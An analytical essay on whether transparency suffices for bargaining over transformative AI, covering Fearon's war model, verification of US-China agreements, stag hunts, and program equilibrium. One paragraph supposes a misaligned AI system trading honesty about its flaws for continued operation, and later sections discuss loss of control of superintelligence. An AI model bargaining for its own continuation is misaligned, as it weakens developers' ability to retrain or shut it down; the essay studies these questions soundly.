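# Is transparency enough for successful bargaining over transformative AI?

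## What is bargained over, and what transparency could mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy or the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies and at least two governments want to reach it first, and they may have to bargain over how it arrives. Bargaining theory, in economics and political science, studies when parties with partly conflicting interests reach an agreement and when they fail to. A common hope is that the parties would reach a deal if each could see the others' capabilities, conduct and intentions. Whether such transparency would be enough depends on why bargaining fails and on exactly what the parties can see.

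### Who bargains, and over what

The United States and China are the obvious pair, and they have started to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold regular exchanges on superintelligence. In November Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Much else is unresolved. The United States still limits which chips Chinese firms can buy, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the most advanced processor they can get under an approved licence is Nvidia's H200. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that on the same trip Trump rejected any international regulation that might control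 or restrain AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is his bottom line or an opening position, and Xi may not be able to either.

Bargaining over chips is bargaining over access. The two states could also bargain over the pace of AI development, over control, meaning who decides what the systems may do, and over how to divide the gains. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that is also a policy recommendation, Washington and Beijing slow the pace by delaying superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) from 2030 to 2040.

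Rival companies face a smaller version of the same list. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, considers developers who want to keep their future systems from fighting each other. They could agree to train the systems in compatible ways, or to build a single joint system through anything from a shared engineering project to a full merger. Either way, they have to bargain. In a merger, they have to agree on how to split the equity, and a joint system needs some rule for trading off their goals against each other.

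AI systems may themselves be parties to the bargaining. A system whose aims differ from its developer's could, for example, offer honest work or a candid account of its own flaws in return for something like continued operation. The negotiation would be lopsided, since the developer can normally retrain the system or switch it off. Systems of more equal strength might bargain among themselves, and Torges imagines them dividing up the resources of space. Good intentions would not guarantee success there. Torges points out that in the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to starting one.

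### What counts as success

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes nearly every attempt at cooperation between states as a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. The parties first have to choose among several agreements that would all be better for everyone than none, and they rank those agreements differently. They then have to make sure everyone keeps to the one they chose. A few agreements more or less enforce themselves (no pilot gains by ignoring air traffic rules, for example), but most give somebody a reason to cheat.

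A successful bargain is one that the parties both reach and keep, and that each prefers to having no deal. What each would get without a deal is called the disagreement point. This standard ignores fairness and everyone outside the negotiation, so two companies could strike a successful bargain that leaves the public worse off. But it does require the parties to keep the deal, so announcing one is not enough. Trump and Xi have reached an understanding about military AI, but it is too early to call it a success because, as TechRadar notes, neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

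Conditions that make a deal easier to enforce can also make it harder to reach. If the parties expect to deal with one another for a long time, each has more to lose by cheating, which makes enforcement easier. But they will also have to live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon shows that this incentive to hold out can delay agreement. A permanent AI treaty may face this problem, since its terms could fix for decades who controls the most valuable technology in the world.

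### Fearon's model

The standard way to think about the disagreement point comes from an earlier article, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995). In it, two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide in any proportion. A's share is x, between 0 and 1, and B's share is 1 − x. The states can either agree on a value of x or fight.

If they fight, A wins the whole prize, worth 1, with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, both positive and in the same units as the prize. A's expected return from fighting is therefore p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B.

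Suppose for simplicity that both states are risk-neutral, so they care only about the average outcome. A prefers a peaceful split to fighting whenever x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which means x is less than p + c_B. Any x between p − c_A and p + c_B therefore suits both. This bargaining range is c_A + c_B wide, and it is never empty because both costs are positive.

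A numerical example can replace the war with an unrestrained race to build transformative AI. The prize is worth 100. A would win the race with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 to duplicated spending, skipped safety tests and sabotage. Without a deal, A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. B gets more than 30 as long as A gets less than 70, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than racing. A split of 60 to 40, for instance, leaves each side 10 better off. Their combined gain of 20 is the amount the race would have wasted.

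Changing the inputs shows what moves the range:

| Situation | A's value without a deal | B's value without a deal | A's share in deals both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins with probability 0.6, race costs each side 10 | 50 | 30 | 50 to 70 |
| Same odds, race costs each side only 2 | 58 | 38 | 58 to 62 |
| A wins with probability 0.8, race costs each side 10 | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |
| A wins with probability 0.6, no other costs, but a 1-in-5 chance that the race ruins the prize for both | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |

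Costs determine how wide the range is, and the odds determine where it falls. A would accept 60 in the first row but refuse it in the third, which is a serious problem if the odds can change after signing. In the last row, a shared risk of disaster widens the range as any other cost would, provided both parties believe in the risk.

In Fearon's set-up, the bargaining range is wider when the losses from fighting are larger relative to the stakes. A government that expects the winner in AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, may therefore see a narrower range than a more sceptical government does. Fearon is one of the sceptics. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by several scholars, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly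 human-level ability or better, will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, open war between the leading states would still be ruinous, and there should be many deals that both prefer to it.

The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that a true probability of A winning exists, and that both states know it exists, even if their estimates of it differ. The second is that neither state likes to gamble, so each would take half the prize for certain over a coin toss for all of it. Aversion to risk widens the range. Fearon thinks leaders who seek risk are rare, but the assumption looks less safe for AI than for territory, because a leader who believes that second place is worth almost nothing will not be much tempted by a guaranteed 40.

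The remaining assumption, that the parties can divide the prize, also seems to fit AI poorly, since two states cannot each hold half of a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon argues that bargainers can usually get around indivisibility by paying cash, conceding on another issue, taking turns or drawing lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that a bargaining range exists even when the issue is indivisible. But Clifton observes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that the loser of a lottery has no reason to concede unless some commitment binds it to the result. The joint system that Torges describes may be a better route for companies, since they would bargain over how many shares each holds in the lead rather than over who gets it.

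### The puzzle

Suppose A and B race anyway, each spending 10, and A wins the prize of 100. A ends up with 90, and B loses 10. Both would have been better off if B had let A have the prize at the start, and the same is true in reverse if B wins. Neither knows beforehand who will win, but both know that racing will waste 20 in total, so why would informed, rational parties ever fail to agree?

An explanation has to show what keeps the parties from finding a deal in the range, or from agreeing to it once they have found it. Two familiar answers don't do this. The lack of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose something so wasteful. Nor is it enough that each side expects to gain. In the example, the race is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both gain from racing, but both would still prefer a deal that gives A 60 and B 40.

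Real parties probably know less than A and B do in the example. Transparency is supposed to fix that, but the word has at least three meanings.

### Three kinds of transparency

Capability transparency means that each party can see what the other can do, including how it would fare without a deal. Two governments would have much of it if they ran the same tests on each other's unreleased models and exchanged the scores. The US-China dialogue is set to provide less. Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. That would show each side how the other tests its models, but not how the models scored. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that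 much of the danger comes from the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, when miscalculation is more likely. If so, the parties need to know each other's scores.

Conduct transparency means that each party can see whether the other is keeping to an agreement. It comes from inspections, monitoring devices and records, which together are usually called verification. For example, under Plan A, the deal at the centre of *AI 2040*, all new and existing AI chips would go to data centres that both countries can audit, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, give an estimate that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that a government could declare to inspectors.

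Decision transparency means that each party can see how the other decides, in the extreme case by reading its source code. People cannot offer this, but AI systems might. Clifton imagines AGIs that let their counterparts inspect copies of them until satisfied about what commitments the originals have. This is difficult with current machine learning because, as Torges notes, a system's rule for accepting or refusing offers may exist only implicitly in what it has learned. A counterpart could therefore have access to the whole system and still be unable to read the rule.

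A party can have any of these without the others. Suppose A and B exchange complete test scores and chip counts on the day they sign a cap on training runs, but admit no inspectors afterwards. Each knows how strong the other was that day, but not whether the other is now cheating. Or suppose inspectors log every large training run and confirm that both sides stay under the cap, but neither side learns what better algorithms the other has developed. Each then knows that the other is complying, but not how well the other would do if the deal collapsed.

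Decision transparency by itself is a stranger case. B might read the program that negotiates for A and find that it accepts any offer above A's estimate of its prospects without a deal, but the estimate is stored in a sealed file. B would then know the rule but not the number it depends on, which is 50 in the example. The reverse is also possible and probably more common. B could know A's chance of winning the race and what the race would cost in money, but not how much A minds paying. If A hardly minds at all, it will refuse anything much below 60. Capability tests would not reveal this, because it is a fact about what A wants.

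### Why bargaining fails

Fearon explains the puzzle mainly by private information and the inability to make binding promises, and gives much less weight to indivisible issues. Clifton revises that list for AI systems. Fearon assumed that parties will settle on an efficient outcome if one is available. Clifton assumes only that each party maximises its own expected utility, so bargaining can also fail through miscoordination. Clifton believes that private information, inability to commit and miscoordination together explain every conflict that leaves all of its rational participants worse off, except for a few implausible edge cases. Clifton treats conflict-prone preferences separately, mainly because they aggravate the other causes. Of all these causes, information alone could remove only private information.

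- Private information: one party knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a reason to keep it back, so the other may gamble on a demand that is too high. If both learn the truth, peaceful deals open up again, though somebody still has to be able to prove the truth and willing to do so.
- Inability to commit: both parties prefer a deal, but at least one would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself, as when a state attacks a rival that is about to overtake it. Perfect information does not help, since both may see the problem clearly and still have no way to make the promise hold.
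- Miscoordination: many deals would suit both parties, and they fail to settle on the same one, for instance because each has already committed itself to a demand that leaves too little for the other. More disclosure does not reliably prevent this, because parties will sometimes have to commit themselves before they know what the others have committed to.
- Conflict-prone preferences: spite, a taste for risk or a refusal ever to forgive makes conflict less costly in a party's own eyes, which narrows the bargaining range and in extreme cases closes it. Information would show the other side what it is dealing with, but the preferences would stay as they are.

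## The view that shared information is enough

Private information is the one cause of bargaining failure that openness could remove, and some people think sufficiently rational parties would face no other. Their argument, which appears in online forums about AI, is that war wastes resources, so two agents will fight only if they disagree about how the war would go, in which case at least one of them must be wrong. Sufficiently rational agents would share what they know until they agreed on the likely result. They would then divide whatever they were disputing in that proportion and keep the resources that a war would have wasted. A and B would settle on the 60 to 40 split.

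Disagreement about the odds of winning can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose A and B must divide 100, and racing for it instead would reduce each side's payoff by 10. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will accept no less than 70 and B no less than 60, which adds up to more than 100. Fearon observes that rational parties should distrust their own estimates here, since each knows that the other has information it lacks. He also draws on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same estimate of its probability. If A and B pooled everything they knew, they would agree on the odds and the bargaining range would return.

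People who hold this view suggest that parties who can't agree on the odds by talking could run a contest that does little harm, such as a simulated war, and commit beforehand to accepting the result. A party whose strength depends on a secret could ask for a larger share on condition that the secret is verified. Sceptics in the same forums reply that an information gap large enough to make the parties fight may also stop them from agreeing on how to close it. Both methods also require binding commitments, which AI systems able to inspect each other's source code might manage better than governments can.

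Real governments also fall short of Harsanyi's principle. Fearon accepts that analysts with identical information may disagree about a coming war, because wars are complicated and analysts are not perfectly rational. AI looks at least as hard to forecast. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. The rest put it lower, although most of them presumably read the same papers. The US and Chinese governments could share all their information and still disagree about who would win.

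### How private information causes a fight

Suppose A and B have not pooled what they know. B has been working in secret, so A does not know how well the work has gone. A thinks there is a 0.8 chance that B is weak and a 0.2 chance that B is strong. A would win a race with probability 0.6 if B is weak, as before, but only 0.3 if B is strong. B knows whether it is weak or strong. The prize is worth 100 and racing costs each side 10.

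A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or races. If it races, a weak B can expect 40 − 10 = 30 and a strong B can expect 70 − 10 = 60. A weak B will therefore accept any demand up to 70, and a strong B any demand up to 40.

| A's demand | Weak B | Strong B | A's average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | accepts | accepts | 40 |
| 70 | accepts | races | 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 |
| More than 70 | races | races | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44 |

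A does best by demanding 70. One time in five, B is strong, the two race, and 20 is wasted. Neither side has miscalculated. A knows the odds and would switch to the safe demand of 40 only if it thought B was strong with probability 0.6 or more. Fearon proves a similar result for states that agree completely about who would win. If A is unsure only how much B minds the costs of fighting, and A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand still carries some risk of war.

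If A can verify B's strength before making its demand, it asks a weak B for 70 and a strong B for 40, and both accept. A's average payoff is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64. A gains 4 compared with before, because the two avoid a conflict that wasted 20 one time in five. This is the best case for capability transparency, because verifying B's strength prevents conflict without changing either party's aims or powers of enforcement.

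The same problem can arise between AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list private information among the main risk factors when such agents interact. They add that it can cause failures even between agents that share a goal.

### Claims without proof

Having B say how strong it is usually doesn't solve the problem, because a weak B would get 60 instead of 30 if A believed it was strong. Both kinds of B therefore have reason to claim to be strong. Fearon shows that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, A should normally demand the same amount whatever B announces, so the risk of war does not change.

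Something like this happened in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and he turned out to mean it. But German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

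B can make its claim more believable by accepting a loss or risk that a weak B would not accept. States do this by building weapons, mobilising troops or making public threats that would be embarrassing to drop. Fearon worries that the most convincing signals could start the conflict they are meant to prevent, because they often work by creating a real danger of war, which a determined state fears less than a bluffer does.

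As long as B cannot prove its strength, no mediator can design a procedure that guarantees a deal in this example. If a procedure always ended in a deal, a weak B and a strong B would both make whatever report earned the larger share, so they would receive the same share on average. That share would have to be at least 60, or a strong B would refuse to take part. A would then get at most 40, but A can expect 44 from racing against a B of unknown strength, so A would refuse.

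Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known result of this kind in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). A seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for the other's value, and the two distributions overlap, so neither can be sure that the buyer values it more. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer does value it more, if both parties take part voluntarily, each reports whatever suits it best, and nobody outside puts in money. The buyer gains by understating its value and the seller by overstating its own, so some worthwhile sales don't happen. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure makes a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, which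 captures about 84% of the potential gains.

The theorem does not carry over directly to war or to a race. It requires the parties to be unsure whether any worthwhile deal exists, whereas in Fearon's model both know that one does. If A and B agree that A would win with probability 0.6 and are unsure only about each other's costs, a 60 to 40 split is better for both than racing, whatever those costs are. A could secure peace by offering that split, but may still demand a larger share and risk a race. Fearon cites the theorem to make the more modest point that private information is probably harder to cope with when the bargaining range is narrow.

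### Why anyone would disclose

If unsupported claims don't work, B needs proof to convince A of its strength, but B gains nothing by providing it. A weak B gets 30 whether or not A can verify its strength. A strong B gets 60 either way, from the race if A can't verify and from the deal if A can. The whole gain of 4 goes to A, so B has no reason to let inspectors in, and it has a reason to keep them out if inspection leaves B any worse off.

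A could share the gain by promising to demand only 35 from a B that proves it is strong. A would then average 63, still more than 60, and a strong B would be 5 better off. But once B has proved its strength, A would prefer to demand 40. B will therefore disclose its strength only if it trusts A's promise, so the information problem has become a commitment problem.

Economists have long argued that parties should disclose their strength anyway, as long as looking strong benefits them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know the quality of their own goods. The same reasoning applies to bargaining. Suppose B's strength is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, all equally likely, and A will concede a share equal to its best estimate of B's strength. B can prove its strength or keep quiet, but it can't forge the proof.

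If every B kept quiet, A would concede the average, 30. A B with a strength of 40 or 50 would do better by proving it, so it does. The remaining strengths are 10, 20 and 30, which average 20, so a B with a strength of 30 proves it too. That lowers the average among the silent to 15, so a B with a strength of 20 does the same. Only the weakest B has nothing to gain by proving its strength, so A can correctly infer from silence that B has a strength of 10. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked between governments, nobody would need to force a country to publish its models' test scores, because refusing would reveal that they were poor.

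The process stops easily, though. If offering proof reduces B's payoff by 6, a B with a strength of 20 would get 14 by proving it and 15 by staying silent, so the two weakest kinds of B stay silent. If B might have no proof to offer because it has never run the relevant test, A can't infer much from its silence. The process may also never start. In the earlier example, A took everything above B's disagreement point, so even a strong B gained nothing by proving its strength.

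Proving strength can also reduce it. Suppose that showing A the evidence halves B's strength, as it might if that strength came from a software flaw that A could then repair. The strongest B would get 25 by revealing the evidence and 30 by staying silent, so no B would reveal it. Fearon describes a similar case in the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and he had better information about both Russian weaknesses and the reforms in his own army. Japan wanted a compromise and might have got one by convincing the Russians of its strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe a bare claim, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning.

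Unraveling also depends on B always wanting to look strong. States sometimes prefer to look weak, for example to preserve a surprise or to avoid seeming the aggressor, and a company with a secret lead might keep quiet so that rivals don't speed up. A could not then tell a weak B from a strong B that was hiding its strength. Finally, B would struggle to prove how much it minds the downsides of a race, because test scores don't measure that.

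### Seeing whether the other side complies

Conduct transparency looks more promising, because the fact to establish is simpler. Suppose A and B have agreed not to build superintelligence, and each decides whether to show restraint or race in secret. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. A party that races alone gets 3, since it wins but runs a greater risk of disaster, and a party that restrains alone gets 0.

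Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each party does better by restraining if the other restrains, because 4 is more than 3, but by racing if the other races, because 2 is more than 0. If the other party restrains with probability q, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when q ≥ 2/3.

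Each party therefore has to be about two-thirds sure that the other will restrain. Fearon thinks two states would easily become that sure by talking, and finds it far-fetched that so few parties would fail to. He may be too confident with these payoffs, because a party that intends to race gets 3 if the other restrains and 2 if it doesn't, so it too would promise to restrain.

Inspection solves this problem, even if it is far from perfect. Suppose A initially thinks B is as likely to be honest as not, and A's inspectors would catch half of all secret racing and never raise a false alarm. A clean report is then certain if B is honest and has a 50% chance if B is cheating. After a clean report, the probability that B is honest is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or exactly two-thirds. So in a stag hunt, the optimists are right that good enough verification is all that's needed.

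If a party racing alone instead gets 5, and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is better whatever the other party does, since 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the parties play it only once, they both race and get 2 each, even though both would prefer 4. Being certain that B will restrain itself does not help, because A would still get 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining itself.

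Restraint also requires a future in which to punish cheating and a way to detect it in time. Suppose A and B face the same choice in every period, and each will race permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. It is low for parties who are impatient or think the game may end soon.

Permanent restraint is worth 4 + 4δ + 4δ² + …, or 4/(1 − δ). If the other side discovers cheating after one period, the cheater gets 5 once and 2 in every later period, which is worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). After multiplying both by 1 − δ, restraint is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. If detection takes two periods, the cheater gets 5 twice and the condition becomes 4 ≥ 5 − 3δ², so δ must be at least the square root of 1/3, about 0.58. If detection takes k periods, the condition is δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

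| Periods before detection | Lowest discount factor that supports restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

Patient governments could keep an agreement even if inspectors were slow. But if both governments expect each period to have an even chance of being the last, perhaps because somebody will complete a superintelligence, δ is at most 0.5. They could then keep an agreement with a lag of one period but not two.

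In AI, the time available for detection may shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. If the country behind secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. In Gan's example, getting away with this is worth 3.2, keeping to the pause 2.5 and an open race 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the same secret programme would need only 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

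Inspectors then have to work harder to find it in time, and both countries have to pay them. By month 19, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to about month 32, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. The pause in *AI 2040* is supposed to last five years.

These dates are illustrative, and Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence. The declining window is a more robust result, since it requires only that computing power keep growing while the two countries stand still. Closer rivals have even less time. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterrence also does not guarantee compliance. A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter a calculating government, but a government that cheats anyway will succeed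 about two times in three.

### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Whether verification is enough depends heavily on which game the parties are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue from the same assumptions that racing is extremely dangerous.

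One danger is war, because a rival that saw such a system coming might attack the data centres before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, which contradicts the case for racing; if it could keep the project secret, which is unlikely; or if its rivals thought they might win, which means a race too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat every army could also destroy the state that built it, and progress fast enough to give a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control the system. A third danger is that even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it the means to overthrow their own government.

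If all this is right, each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only because it feared the other was racing. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They also expect it to be fairly easy, because a project on this scale would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, though they concede that smaller or scattered training runs would be harder to find.

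Shared information could be imperfect and still be enough under the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use as an illustration. Each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does.) If a state believes the other will show restraint with probability q, it should do the same when 10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q), so it needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will.

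But they also describe a case in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. Loss of control and Chinese dominance would each be as bad as possible. Racing is then rational, since a 10% risk of disaster is better than a 20% risk. The United States would do better to hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China was holding back too. Inspectors who could provide 11% confidence might fall far short of providing 90%.

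The argument depends even more on the assumption about survival. In the second case, the United States gains nothing from winning except protection from defeat, so it would never race if China were certain to restrain itself. If it valued supremacy enough to accept a 10% risk for it, it would race whatever China did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman exclude this possibility by assuming that states seek security rather than dominance. Yet they also quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2024 wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government that shared this aim, even for defensive reasons, would probably see winning as more than a way to avoid losing.

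Roussel and colleagues count supremacy as a benefit and calculate how bad loss of control must be to outweigh it. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. Pausing removes that risk and slows a state down, but the state can still win. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. The formulas then give a stag hunt if losing control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above that range, each state pauses whatever the other does, and below it they face a prisoner's dilemma.

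Another problem in an unequal race is that the leader may pause while the other state races. This happens if the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. More trust would not help, since the state behind would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt therefore depends on how bad each thinks loss of control would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also rank the outcomes as a stag hunt, with mutual restraint first and racing alone second, and they make cooperation conditional on the leading nations coming to understand the risks. Shared information then has a role outside Fearon's model. Joint tests that showed both governments how easily an advanced system escapes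 control could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, even if neither government learned anything about the other.

Roussel and colleagues think that perceptions are moving in this direction. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the safety institutes that governments began founding in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. Most of this evidence shows what researchers and the public fear, and governments may not act on those fears. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and he was still rejecting international regulation of AI when he went to Shenzhen.

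If governments do value supremacy that highly, Katzke and Futerman's other main assumption, a decisive military advantage, makes restraint harder to sustain. Repetition can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma only if the victim of cheating can still punish it. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but would each like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can threaten to retaliate next time, because the loser will be dead. A decisive military advantage could have the same effect if retaliation came too late. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay that applies Fearon's two main causes of war to superintelligence, therefore treats the inability to make binding promises as a greater danger than private information.

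## AI systems that can read each other's decision procedures

Two gunslingers could make peace if each handed the decision to shoot over to a machine, let the other read how the machine worked, and could not take the decision back. People can't do this, but AI systems might be able to. A program can be written to show restraint only towards programs that would show restraint in return, and the other side can verify this conditional commitment by reading the program. Decision transparency might therefore make promises binding, which inspectors and test scores cannot do.

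### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz worked out this idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his model, players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions themselves. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action for its player. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

In the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma as before, each party gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A could submit a program that restrains if the other program's code is identical to its own and races otherwise.

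| B submits | A's program | B's program | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | restrains | restrains | 4 |
| A program that always races | races | races | 2 |
| A program that always restrains | races | restrains | 0 |
| The same rule with one variable renamed | races | races | 2 |

If A submits this program, B does best by submitting it too, and vice versa. Both then show restraint, even though they play only once and no court enforces it.

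In the ordinary game, A's choice has no effect on B's. Here A can race only by submitting a different program, which B's program reads before it acts. B's program therefore punishes the betrayal as it happens, which matters if B would be unable to punish it later.

Readable programs add a good outcome, but both parties racing is still an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always races, A can't get more than 2 whatever it submits. More generally, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that any equilibrium of the ordinary game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium however much the programs can see of each other.

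### Programs that need not match

The last row of the table shows that the identical-code rule is fragile. B has adopted the same policy as A, but they race because their code differs in a variable name. Developers in two countries would not write identical code by accident, so they would have to agree on every character beforehand.

One alternative is a program that searches for a proof that its counterpart will restrain, and races if it finds none. Two copies of this program will both restrain, even though each does so only if it can first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, which says that a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the program restrains when it meets its copy. It can be proved from the code that if a proof of P exists, the program will find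 it and restrain, which makes P true. So P is provable, and both copies find the proof and restrain. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still works for a program that searches only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

Nobody can exploit such a cautious program, because it never restrains without proof that the other side will too. A more trusting version, which restrains unless it can prove that its counterpart will race, is less safe. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the two versions must choose opposite actions when they meet with the same search limit. Each program is the other with the two actions swapped, so swapping the actions in any proof about one gives an equally long proof about the other. Since the cautious program never restrains alone, the trusting one does, and gets 0. The cautious program races because it found no proof that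 the other would restrain, not because it was designed to exploit anyone.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a different method, based on simulation, in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program restrains unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies the result. Without the ε chance of restraining unconditionally, two such programs would never finish, because each would simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

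When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The last run restrains, and each earlier run copies the one it started, back to the real game, so both parties always restrain. A program that always races when it plays Oesterheld's gets 5 with probability ε and 2 otherwise. If ε is 5%, that averages 2.15, well below the 4 it would get from mutual restraint.

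*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that Oesterheld's program and the cautious proof-searcher both restrain when they meet. The same note describes a pairing that fails, between Oesterheld's program and a stricter one that also requires its counterpart to race reliably against programs that always race. Oesterheld's program occasionally restrains against such programs, so the stricter program races against it.

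Simulation gets harder with more parties. With three, each run either stops, with probability ε, or simulates the other two programs, so it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). If ε is 5%, that is 1.9 new runs, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting all the programs read the same random numbers, so that they all stop at the same depth.

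### What conditional commitments make possible

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet extended the idea beyond the prisoner's dilemma in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). They assume complete information, so every party knows what each outcome is worth to every other. The parties can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can draw lots together. Under these conditions, any feasible outcome that gives each party more than it could guarantee itself alone is an equilibrium.

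In the prisoner's dilemma, each party can guarantee itself a payoff of 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, but so is a lottery in which both restrain with probability 0.6 and A races alone with probability 0.4. A then averages 4.4 and B only 2.4. B would accept this if A's program would race in response to anything else.

The theorem deals with both the inability to make promises and the indivisible prize, since programs can bind the loser of a lottery before the draw. Clifton concludes that fully informed parties are stuck with wasteful equilibria only if they can't make credible conditional commitments, or if the prize is indivisible and they can't randomise. But the payoff a party can guarantee itself may be lower than its disagreement point. If A could sabotage B more severely than it would in an ordinary race, the theorem would also allow deals that leave B with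 less than the 30 it expects from racing.

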